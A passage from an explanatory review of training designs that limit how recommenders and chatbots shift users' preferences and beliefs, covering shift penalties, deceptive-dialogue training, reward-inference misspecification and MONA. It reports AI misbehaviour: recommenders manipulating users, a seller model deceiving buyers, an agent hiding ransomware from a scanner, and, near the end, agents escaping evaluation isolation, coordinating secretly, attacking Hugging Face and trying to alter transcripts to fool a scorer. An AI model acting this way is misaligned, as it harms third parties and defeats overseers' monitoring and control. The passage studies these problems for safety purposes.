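| Estimated: natural shift | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.48 | 4.41 |
| Estimated sum | 8.91 | 14.87 | 7.17 | 15.15 |

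A recommender trained with the penalty entirely inside the model scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as much as one trained on them directly. The penalty also reduced engagement by less here, 14%, partly because the unpenalized recommender trained in the model got less engagement.

The estimates are least reliable where a designer most needs them. For the unpenalized recommender trained in the model, the estimated sum is 7.17 but the true sum is 3.36, so a company that approved any recommender with an estimated sum above 7 would wrongly approve this one. Nearly all of the error comes from the natural-shift score, which depends on how users' preferences would otherwise have changed. The model estimates it at 1.48, when the true value is −1.83. Its estimate of current engagement is much closer, at 6.49 instead of 6.40. In a separate test in the paper's appendix, estimates of counterfactual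 preferences were also generally worse than the others.

The researchers stress that the estimates keep the recommenders in the same order. This holds by a wide margin between penalized and unpenalized recommenders, but not between the two penalized ones. The recommender trained on the true users scores higher with them (16.05 against 15.52), while the one trained inside the learned model scores higher under that model (15.15 against 14.87). The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if a recommender learns to exploit the errors of the simulator that trains it.

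The baseline was also easier to estimate here than it would be on most platforms, because half of the logged runs came from a recommender that showed the full range of content 80% of the time. The network was therefore trained on data from something close to the random recommender it later had to simulate.

### A wrong choice model

The researchers repeated the estimation test with wrong values of β around the circle. The network's predictions of preferences stayed close to those of exact inference, which uses full knowledge of how the users change and gives the best possible predictions. Larger errors in β made the network's predictions worse. A wrong choice model also made the network worse at predicting users' picks. Since a company can observe picks, it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best.

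This is a fairly mild test because only the values of β were wrong, and the simulated users still chose by the logit rule that the method assumes. The researchers also report only the effect on the estimates, not on a recommender trained with them. Real people may pick an item because it is at the top of the page or because a friend mentioned it, and the method would count those choices as evidence of their preferences.

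### Changes the penalty cannot tell apart

No list of safe shifts can be complete, so the penalty also falls on changes that people welcome. Suppose a recommender shows a viewer a Korean film that a random feed would almost never have included, and she comes to love Korean cinema. Neither her initial self nor her natural-shift self shares the taste, so the objective discounts her enjoyment of every later Korean film. The paper does not claim that its metrics capture what is good for users, but presents the weighted sum as a hedge between several imperfect definitions of value. The hedge works when the definitions fail in different cases, but here the discovery is scored as a loss under both safe shifts.

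Other changes go unpenalized because D depends only on how a person's different selves would value the items she actually picks. For example, her natural-shift preferences might be (0.8, −0.6), meaning she likes cooking and dislikes politics, and the recommender might move them to (0.8, 0.6). If she keeps picking cookery videos, both selves value them at 0.8, so the distance from her natural preferences is zero even though her attitude to politics has reversed. The penalty applies only once she starts picking political clips. Such a reversal can happen in the method's own model, because the whole slate affects a user's preferences, including the headlines she scrolls past.

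D also does not depend on how the change came about. An honest argument and a frightening rumour that leave someone with the same tastes receive the same score. The method rewards overlap, in the sense that past and hypothetical selves would have enjoyed the same items. It does not represent a person's consent or the quality of her reasons, which seems to me a larger gap than any error in the estimates, since better data would not close it.

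The researchers also concede that the preferences they model only summarize momentary behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A vector fitted to clicks mostly describes short-term wants, so a recommender could keep a user's clicks close to the baseline while her sense of identity changes greatly.

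### Penalties on opinions

Control theorists have since built shift penalties into recommenders that act on opinions instead of tastes. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model many users who influence one another on several topics. For a single user and a single topic, let x be her opinion, with 0 as neutral, let u be the stance of what the recommender shows her, and let x₀ be the opinion she would settle on without it. The recommender minimizes the total over time of

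−a·x·u + p·x² + d·(x − x₀)² + e·u².

The first term rewards agreement between the user's opinion and the recommendation, as a proxy for engagement. The second, third, and fourth penalize extreme opinions, departures from the uncontrolled opinion, and strong recommendations, respectively. Unlike D, the third term penalizes a shift in either direction, whether or not the user enjoys what she is shown. With several users, a further term keeps recommendations to connected users similar.

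The main result limits how much weight engagement can have. For a given opinion, the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is u = ax/(2e), and inserting it reduces the first and last terms to −(a²/4e)x². An extreme opinion is therefore costly overall only if

p + d > a²/(4e).

If p, d and e are all 1, the engagement weight a must stay below about 2.8. Doubling a requires quadrupling the penalties on extremity and deviation. Mariano and Frasca prove that a version of this condition for whole networks guarantees a stable system. They also construct cases in which the condition fails. In one, exactly on the boundary, the optimal recommender sends every opinion back at more than twice its strength, and opinions grow without limit. In another, no optimal recommendation exists. These cases resemble Bob's threshold of 0.82 because in both models a penalty too small relative to the engagement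 reward leaves the incentive in place.

The penalty on extreme opinions itself creates an incentive to influence people. Ignoring the terms for engagement and recommendations, the total penalty is lowest when a person's opinion is x = d·x₀/(p + d). When p equals d, the system is therefore rewarded for making everyone hold their views half as strongly as they would have without it. A platform might defend this as a remedy for polarization, but the system would still be changing people's opinions.

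The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the recommender observes every opinion and knows how users influence each other. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) drops these assumptions and uses only clicks to balance click-through rate against a penalty on extreme opinions. However, it must assume that opinions settle before the recommender acts again. It also penalizes only extremity, so the recommender can move a user from one moderate opinion to another without penalty.

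### Penalties on false beliefs

Chatbots change beliefs more directly than tastes, and belief changes are easier to design a penalty for because many beliefs can be checked against the facts. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use this to separate the size of a change from its direction. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it has one. Her estimate falls to 0 if the seller tells her the truth and rises to 1 if the seller lies. A measure of the change alone, which the paper calls deceptive regret, gives 0.5 in both cases. The paper's own measure, belief misalignment, is how much further she is from the truth after the conversation than before it, averaged over the seller's messages. With one message, it gives −0.5 for the honest seller and +0.5 for the liar.

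Unlike a penalty on shifts, a penalty on misalignment thus does not penalize beneficial changes. Its drawback here is that preferences have no reference point comparable to the fact about the garage. Safe shifts are supposed to fill that role for preferences, but they are a much weaker reference point.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play a seller who persuades a buyer to view a house. Another language model played the buyer, and a further one estimated what the buyer believed. The training data were 9,700 pairs of dialogues. The table gives some of the results, with higher misalignment meaning a more misled buyer:

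| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for low deception and high task reward | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO is a training method that learns from examples labelled good or bad. PPO cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Task reward fell by a quarter, although the paper says PPO achieved this "without significant sacrifice to task performance". Scores varied widely around the averages from dialogue to dialogue, with standard deviations above 0.2. Supervised training on filtered dialogues deserves more attention than the paper gives it, since it halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

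As with the recommenders, the same measure served as the training signal and produced the final score. Twenty annotators had earlier rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79 and with the size of the belief change at 0.74. The two correlations may be close because few conversations in these tasks moved the listener far towards the truth.

### Measurements on real people

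No published experiment appears to have trained a recommender or chatbot with a penalty on preference shifts and then tested it on real users. Researchers have worked on some of the necessary parts separately. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fits a model of changing tastes to real logs and tracks, for example, a reader whose interest in children's books drops sharply. It aims to keep recommendations up to date with such shifts, not to limit those the recommender causes. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, could in principle be used to penalize lock-in, which a penalty on D from initial preferences would encourage. But outside researchers see only a biased fraction of the data the recommender uses.

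For chatbots, experiments can supply the baseline that the 2022 method had to simulate. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to versions of a model that sought or avoided a relationship with the user, at several intensities, and followed their preferences over 20 daily sessions. The version that avoids relationships could take the place of the random recommender, and the difference between the groups would estimate the induced shift without a model of the users. However, this estimate describes groups, while the penalized objective needs one for each user at each step. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also measures shifts in users' beliefs during conversations with a manipulative chatbot, to test whether an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics protects users.

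*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to proposing a shift penalty for a deployed assistant. It tests whether a preference model (a chatbot's reward model) favors disempowering answers, such as those that make a value judgment the user ought to make herself. The researchers generated increasingly large sets of candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring answer from each. The preference model sometimes gave the highest score to a disempowering answer when a better one was available, though it had no strong tendency to do so. Because ratings may mostly reflect people's satisfaction in the moment, the paper recommends training preference models with an explicit signal for empowerment. Like the terms for initial and natural-shift preferences, that signal would have to come from something other than the user's immediate reaction.

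## The human models these designs need

Training on a user's immediate reactions requires no model of the user. Each design in the earlier sections needs something that her reactions alone don't provide, such as a forecast or a comparison with another version of her. The table lists what each design requires us to know about people and the error that would damage it most.

| Design | What somebody has to know | Most damaging error |
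|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | How much a person can change within one step | Choosing a step long enough for influence to pay off inside it |
| MONA | How useful an action will turn out to be for this person | An overseer who misses how the action will change her |
| Decoupled approval | How good an action would be that nobody took | Influence that raises some ratings more than others |
| Evaluation by initial preferences | How her earlier self would rate situations she had never met | A reward model that extrapolates wrongly |
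| Natural-shift baseline | How her preferences would have developed without the system | A baseline that earlier recommendations have already shaped |
| Penalty on estimated shifts | How preferences lead to choices, and how content changes preferences | A wrong choice model or dynamics model that hides a harmful shift |

MONA's requirement depends on how the designer builds the approval, but an overseer who forecasts how useful something will be to a person usually has to forecast how that person will respond to it. In the clickbait example, the editor expected a reaction worth 5 from a reader who still trusted the service and 1 from a disillusioned one. If she thinks clickbait disillusions readers with probability q, it scores 8 + 5 − 4q, and news scores 10. Clickbait scores lower than news only if q is above 75%. If she puts the risk at 70%, the system trained on her approval still serves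 clickbait, even though she understands the danger fairly well.

Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval is less demanding in one respect, because the overseer only has to rank actions correctly, not estimate their value. Her model of people can leave out influence if influence shifts all her ratings equally, but Bob's case showed that this is a strong condition.

The last three designs in the table require an explicit estimate of what a person prefers or would have preferred. In a recommender, that estimate is based mostly on users' behaviour.

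### Different preferences, same choices

Bob can watch either a conspiracy clip or a cookery video, and he picks the clip. Here are two explanations:

| Value of the clip | Value of the cookery video | How Bob chooses | His pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what he values most | Clip |
| 0 | 1 | Takes what he values least | Clip |

The second rule looks absurd as a general account of a person, but a milder version describes someone who compulsively opens whatever upsets him. More observations can't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same choices if all the values are reversed along with the rule.

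Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. It always needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns preferences into actions. The choice model in the shift-penalty method is a simple example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where the rule is also unknown. They call the rule a planner p, so a person with reward function R follows the policy p(R). Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

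So behaviour alone rules out no preferences. If a system knows only how a person has behaved, then whatever it does for her, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which the system falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. This follows from an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually escape this kind of problem, favours the wrong answers here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short explanation is that Bob wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he wants, at each moment, exactly the action he takes. Both are barely longer than a description of his behaviour alone. Reversing both the planner and the reward function,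 as in the table above, also adds almost no length, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

An explanation that people would accept probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer would have to include that difference. This part of their argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest.

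People nevertheless read each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. In one example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could normally tell which by watching her play when she knew his cards, but only if the observer already assumed that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

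A platform that fits a choice model to its logs makes an assumption of this kind and should state it. Usually the assumption is that people choose what they value more often than what they don't. This is reasonable for someone choosing a film for the evening but doubtful for someone still scrolling at three in the morning. A measure of unwanted influence matters most for users like the second.

### What a slightly wrong model does

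No behavioural model of people will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly right model still leads to nearly right inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it may not, but that it will under certain conditions. They represent a person's preferences by parameters θ and infer the value that makes her observed actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts her action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse.

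The negative result covers settings with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any assumed model, any dataset and any error ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and whose most likely actions are the ones in the dataset. Yet the preferences inferred for that person have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

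Their example has actions between 0 and 1 and a parameter θ between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 1 prefers actions near 1, and someone with θ near 0 prefers actions near 0. Suppose the dataset contains only the action 0.9. Under the standard model, this suggests that θ is near 1. Now imagine a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that when her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose an action in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. Her action still falls in that interval less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes her behavior very well. But for her, the observed action is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

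Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues say as much: the construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be. Their positive result excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

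(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person and the model),

where the average covers the situations she actually gets into. Under this assumption, halving the model's error halves the bound on the error in her preferences.

For a person whose discount factor γ the model gets wrong, they also bound the divergence itself:

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ_assumed − γ_true| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)),

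where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward in absolute terms. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed γ of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, this comes to 20. For comparison, a model that predicts an action 1% of the time when the person takes it 99% of the time has a divergence of about 4.5. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but it promises nothing useful at this distance.

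Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. One test used recordings from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred reward improved steadily. But this task was much simpler than inferring a person's changing tastes, because the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, a single fixed number.

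### When no guarantee survives

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion by allowing every possible reward function. They examine the standard behavioural models, including one that assumes perfect choices and another, Boltzmann rationality, that assumes noisy choices in which better actions are more likely. The perfect-choice model is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. A compulsive user does not meet that condition, because what she does most often is not best by her own standards.

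If the inferred reward function has to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates error only in β, the parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. The misspecification test in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* varied β, so its mild results provide little evidence about the effects of other errors.

None of the standard human models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, though they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite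 ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, so in the worst case the inferred preferences have almost nothing to do with the real ones.

The reason lies in a change to the reward function that leaves behaviour the same. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on where the run began, so a person with discount factor γ behaves identically with or without them. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.91 therefore cannot choose between R and

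R + 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

But suppose Bob's true γ is 0.90. The extra terms then equal 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is harmless, plus a harmful remainder of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 10,000 when Bob's feed is full of conspiracy content and 0 otherwise, the remainder adds a bonus of 100 for every step that ends with such a feed. The algorithm cannot rule out this bonus from Bob's behaviour, and if the error in γ were smaller, a larger Φ would produce the same bonus.

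Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst case, since a single bad pair of reward functions defeats the guarantee. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to select a Φ of 10,000. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the permitted reward functions to exclude such pairs, but the designer then has to be sure that the true one is still permitted. Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on such a restriction. Strong log-concavity cannot hold if two different values of θ produce the same behaviour, because a value halfway between them would have to make every action more probable, and the probabilities cannot all rise because they must sum to one. Their bound therefore applies only after someone has removed the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit.

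In practice, the kind of mistake in a human model seems to matter as much as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that assumes the correct type of bias with inference that assumes everyone is Boltzmann-rational, in random decision problems and a driving task. Assuming the wrong type did much more harm than any difference between the biases themselves. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice implies that she likes the nearby reward almost as much as the better one, or more. A recommender makes the same mistake if it treats a click on the first item in a list as a rejection of the twentieth, which the user never saw. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues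 in which errors about the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

Even when the behavioural model is exactly right, evaluation by initial preferences has a further problem, because it applies a reward model to situations the system creates later. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that none of the standard models guarantees a reward function that still picks the right policies once the consequences of actions change. Suppose a user often accepts invitations to an online debate, and half of these debates are friendly and half are hostile. Her choices reveal only the average value of a debate, say 5. She may value friendly ones at 10 and hostile ones at 0, or both at 5. If a new system makes every debate hostile, her recorded preferences support a forecast of either 0 or 5. Asking her about each kind separately would help, as long as she can judge any kind she has not yet experienced.

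### How real people change

A behavioural model describes how people choose at a given moment. The natural-shift baseline and the shift penalty also need a model of how people change over time, and there is less evidence for this kind of model. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* cites experiments in which changing the displayed content affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. However, it notes that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence recommenders cause in practice.

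Researchers have often filled the gap with rules they wrote themselves. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern assume that a user's tastes move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. Such a rule can show what would happen if people's tastes changed that way, but people also tire of things they like and get used to things they dislike.

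Learning the rule from logs avoids writing it by hand, but the logs may not contain enough information to identify it. Suppose a platform shows a viewer a cookery video every evening for two weeks, and she watches a little less of it each time. She may be temporarily tired of cookery and regain her interest after a week's break, or she may have lost interest for good. Both explanations fit the log equally well, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a recommender that varies its programme. Only a log that includes breaks can distinguish between them. The 2022 method's developers hope that real logs will be varied enough to do this, because they are collected under many different recommenders.

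In the feed experiment on X, some effects lasted after users left the algorithmic feed. This suggests testing whether a dynamics model can predict lasting effects, which is harder than predicting clicks. A model in which every change reverses once its cause is gone would be wrong about these users, even if it predicted their clicks well. If the effects lasted because of the accounts these users still followed, a model needs to include both people's preferences and how they change their own surroundings.

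### Simulated people as evidence

Most experiments on these designs replace people with simulations, so the results depend on how closely the simulations resemble real people. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard behavioural models. Even the "real human" policy in Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test is a simulation. It was fitted to the pooled play of ten people and may not match any one of them.

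Language models make more flexible stand-ins for people. Liang and colleagues used one as a shop customer, and Abdulhai and colleagues used one as a house buyer. Liang and colleagues also checked their main result with real participants. Abdulhai and colleagues' annotators only judged how deceptive a dialogue was, which doesn't show that human buyers would have come to believe what the simulated buyer did.

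A simulated user could also accurately predict which of two videos a person will pick today and still be far too easy, or far too hard, to persuade of a conspiracy theory. To check how well it predicts changes in belief, researchers could give it the same conversations that participants had in a persuasion experiment and compare the shifts. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot moved belief by similar amounts toward whichever side it argued. These opposite shifts nearly cancelled, leaving an average across the two groups of less than one point, so a simulator that matched only that average would make persuasion look almost harmless.

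### A model that can predict influence can help to plan it

Better models of people would help with most of the problems above, but they could also be misused. A model that can forecast what a user will be like after a month with one recommender can do the same for a thousand recommenders, so anyone who wants a particular change in users can search for the recommender that produces it. Designers therefore seem to face a dilemma, since they need an accurate model to detect harmful influence, but the same model could help someone cause it.

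In the 2022 experiments, for example, the researchers trained an unpenalized recommender for comparison. It learned to shift preferences while training entirely inside the user model that they had built to detect such shifts.

A system may manipulate a person even when it is trying to serve her preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider such a system, which can override her behaviour by manipulation or by force. If she is less than fully rational, the system can gain by taking over her choices, because it would choose better than she does by her own standards. The man who always drinks one unit less than he aims for is an example, because the system needs an accurate model of his bias to know that frightening him will work.

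Uncertainty about preferences can add to the incentive. Suppose a system assigns probability ε to the view that Bob's preferences as a believer are what he really wants in that state, and otherwise judges the content by natural Bob's rating of −100. Once Bob is converted, showing him content has an expected value of 100ε − 100(1 − ε) per step, which exceeds the 10 from inaction only if ε is above 55%. But if some other content would produce a believer who rated it at 2,000, ε would only need to be just over 5%. A system that can choose what people come to want will therefore tend to choose the preferences that are easiest to satisfy in large amounts.

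One reply to the dilemma is to use the user model only for evaluation. The company trains its recommender without access to the model, then a separate team tests the finished recommender on the model and decides whether to release it. The recommender never receives the model's forecasts as a reward, so it cannot learn to produce a change by practising on simulated people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes this kind of check before deployment, but it also proposes penalizing unwanted shifts during training. That penalty requires the model's estimates throughout training, so a designer who uses the model only for evaluation has to give it up.

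Evaluation also requires less accuracy from the model than planning does. To reject a recommender, the model only has to be accurate enough to detect serious problems, whereas training a recommender inside the model will push it towards actions whose effects the model forecasts too favourably. The over-optimistic estimates in the 2022 experiments are a warning about this. An imperfect model may therefore be useful for checking recommenders well before it is safe to train them in it.

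The separation weakens if the company repeats the check often enough. Suppose it builds 100 recommenders, ten of them manipulative, and the model has a 90% chance of detecting each manipulative one. If its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one manipulative recommender passes. If manipulation raises engagement and the company releases the most engaging recommender that passed, it will probably release a manipulative one. This is selection in an outer loop, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and it favors manipulation that the model fails to detect. A company could reduce the problem by limiting the number of attempts, or by giving the model to an outside evaluator who reports only a pass or a failure, though even those results reveal something over many rounds.

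Keeping the human model out of training slows the learning of influence but doesn't remove the original incentive, since a model-free learner can still discover influence through trial and error on real users. To learn that a certain sequence of videos changes people over six months, a recommender without a simulator needs many users and six months for each round of trials. With a good simulator, it could try millions of sequences in an afternoon. The case for using these models only in evaluation is therefore strongest for slow influence, which overseers are also least likely to notice on their own.

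## The cost in capability

Keeping a human model out of training slows learning, because the system must rely on trials with real users. A company that adopts one of the other designs will usually see its system's scores fall. Some of the lost reward may have come from influence, which the design was meant to remove, and some may have come from useful plans that the system can no longer learn. These designs also require labour that the score doesn't include, since somebody has to supply forecasts, judge actions that nobody took, or estimate preferences.

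### What a lower score contains

Over ten steps, a system that converts Bob earns 800 from his own ratings, while one that leaves him alone earns 100. A company that stops converting him therefore loses seven eighths of its reward, all of which came from influencing him. By natural Bob's ratings, the same change raises the total by 1,100, from −1,000 to 100. Engagement is a misleading measure here because the old system changed the person giving the ratings, so any comparison based on them favours that system.

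A fair comparison needs a measure that the system cannot influence. Farquhar and colleagues used hidden tests in their coding task, and MONA did better on them despite earning a lower measured reward. Liang and colleagues could rely on what the televisions in their simulated shop could do, which the chatbot could not change. A recommender has no equivalent measure for people's tastes. A company could ask people who have never used the service to rate what it shows, but they may differ from its users in other ways, and they would undervalue tastes that users were glad to acquire.

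The table gives one result or worked example for each design and the loss it mostly reflects.

| Design | Result | Loss it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Alternating clickbait and news earns 9 every two steps, when steady news would earn 10 | Useful plans |
| MONA | Loan decisions fall back to the best score possible without using nationality | Reward from the hack, which was meant to go |
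| Decoupled approval | Return of 13.7, against 14.8 for standard training on incorruptible feedback | Useful plans, though the gap is barely larger than the variation between runs |
| Initial preferences | The cook's robot blocks a move that would improve the team's score | Useful plans |
| Natural-shift baseline | Accuracy barely falls in the simulated news service | Little of either, at the price of slightly longer training |
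| Penalty on estimated shifts | Engagement falls by about 30% | Influence and useful plans, in unknown proportions |

The 30% drop in engagement under the penalty is the hardest figure to interpret. Some of the lost engagement came from users whom the recommender had pushed towards tastes that were easier to serve. But the penalty also applies when users' tastes change because they discover something they welcome, so it is unclear from the total how much of the loss is regrettable.

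None of these figures includes human labour, because programs supplied the feedback. In the MONA gridworld and the Unlock Door task, the approval came from agents that could already do the task, and a company that had such an agent would have little need to train another. With human overseers, an agent that takes fifty steps per task may need fifty judgments, whereas ordinary training could use one score for the result. This adds less work if the company already collects feedback on each step, as in the coding and loan experiments.

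Fitting a model to a sample of judgments would spread the work of collecting them over many steps, but using that model in place of the judgments may reduce capability, as Heath's learned approval did. Heath attributes that loss to too little training, so a longer run might recover much of it.

### Strategies that no overseer can foresee

MONA's distinctive limitation is that it struggles to learn plans that work for reasons its overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. An overseer who thinks a move is a blunder predicts a bad position after it,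 and a system trained one step at a time has no other information about where the move leads.

The MONA paper also points out that AlphaGo's Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or an exploit. People may be unable to tell which it is, and may not realize they need to check. The value of what MONA gives up therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the reward.

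If a tutoring system is scored by a sound exam a year later and finds an odd order of lessons that raises marks, it has probably made a real discovery. But if a recommender is scored by a user's viewing time and finds a baffling sequence of videos that doubles it, the sequence may have worked by changing the user, and viewing time can't show whether it did. The objection that these training designs would rule out discoveries like AlphaGo's Move 37 is therefore weakest when the reward comes from people's reactions, which is also when influence is the main concern.

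MONA gives up strategies that people can't understand, but it can still do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitating an expert as a "0-step" improvement on that expert, and MONA with the expert's approval as a one-step improvement.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the expert has a 10% chance of making a careless mistake at each step. A perfect imitator copies her mistakes, so it completes only 35% of tasks without a mistake (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If she reliably recognizes the right action when she judges it, a system trained on her approval can avoid nearly all of these mistakes. It can also use plans she would never have thought of but can understand when she sees them. But it cannot learn a plan if she doesn't see its merit when shown it. A stronger overseer, such as another Go program, might have approved Move 37, but somebody would have to trust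 that overseer's forecasts.

### Advice from January 2025, and the summer of 2026

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and expected developers to detect and patch most reward hacking before it did catastrophic damage, so they advised better monitoring first. Patching works only if developers can notice the problem, fix it without breaking the system, and replace the system, all in time.

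Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for any safety property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, if the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all. In their example, an agent trained to make money through a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developer then uses the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward the compression, because the overseer sees no benefit in it. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

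Laboratories have since trained models to work alone for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, which the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole runs, then restored limited access. MONA's developers had advised roughly this course.

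A more serious incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity evaluations, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

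Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would check these for cheating. The attack had the form of a multi-step reward hack, because breaking into another company's systems earned no reward unless it later helped to fool the scorer.

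The incident also shows why the tradeoff with capability is difficult. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says in one heading that persistence is "valuable" but can amplify misalignment. In a passage quoted on Manton Reece's blog (2026), the company says that the agents rarely gave up on tasks, even ones that appeared impossible. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a long task gets difficult, so training away this persistence would remove much of the agent's value.

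These events weaken the premise that possible harm is limited, and they show that a fix can come late. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents about a week after most of the activity had ended. But the events do not show that MONA would have prevented the attack. The agents acted during an evaluation, and a model that has become persistent in training may pursue a hack even when no current reward encourages it. MONA's language-model experiments also had only two steps, so they give little indication of how much capability an agent that issues thousands of commands would lose if trained this way.

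The advice to avoid MONA therefore still makes sense as a way to preserve capability, but less so as a judgment about risk. MONA's developers made an exception for systems whose problems could cause a catastrophe before anyone could patch them, and agents that can reach real networks now seem to fall under it. The advice also had little to do with gradual influence on users, because a chatbot can make people more dependent on it for years without causing a catastrophe.

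### Cheaper remedies for ordinary training

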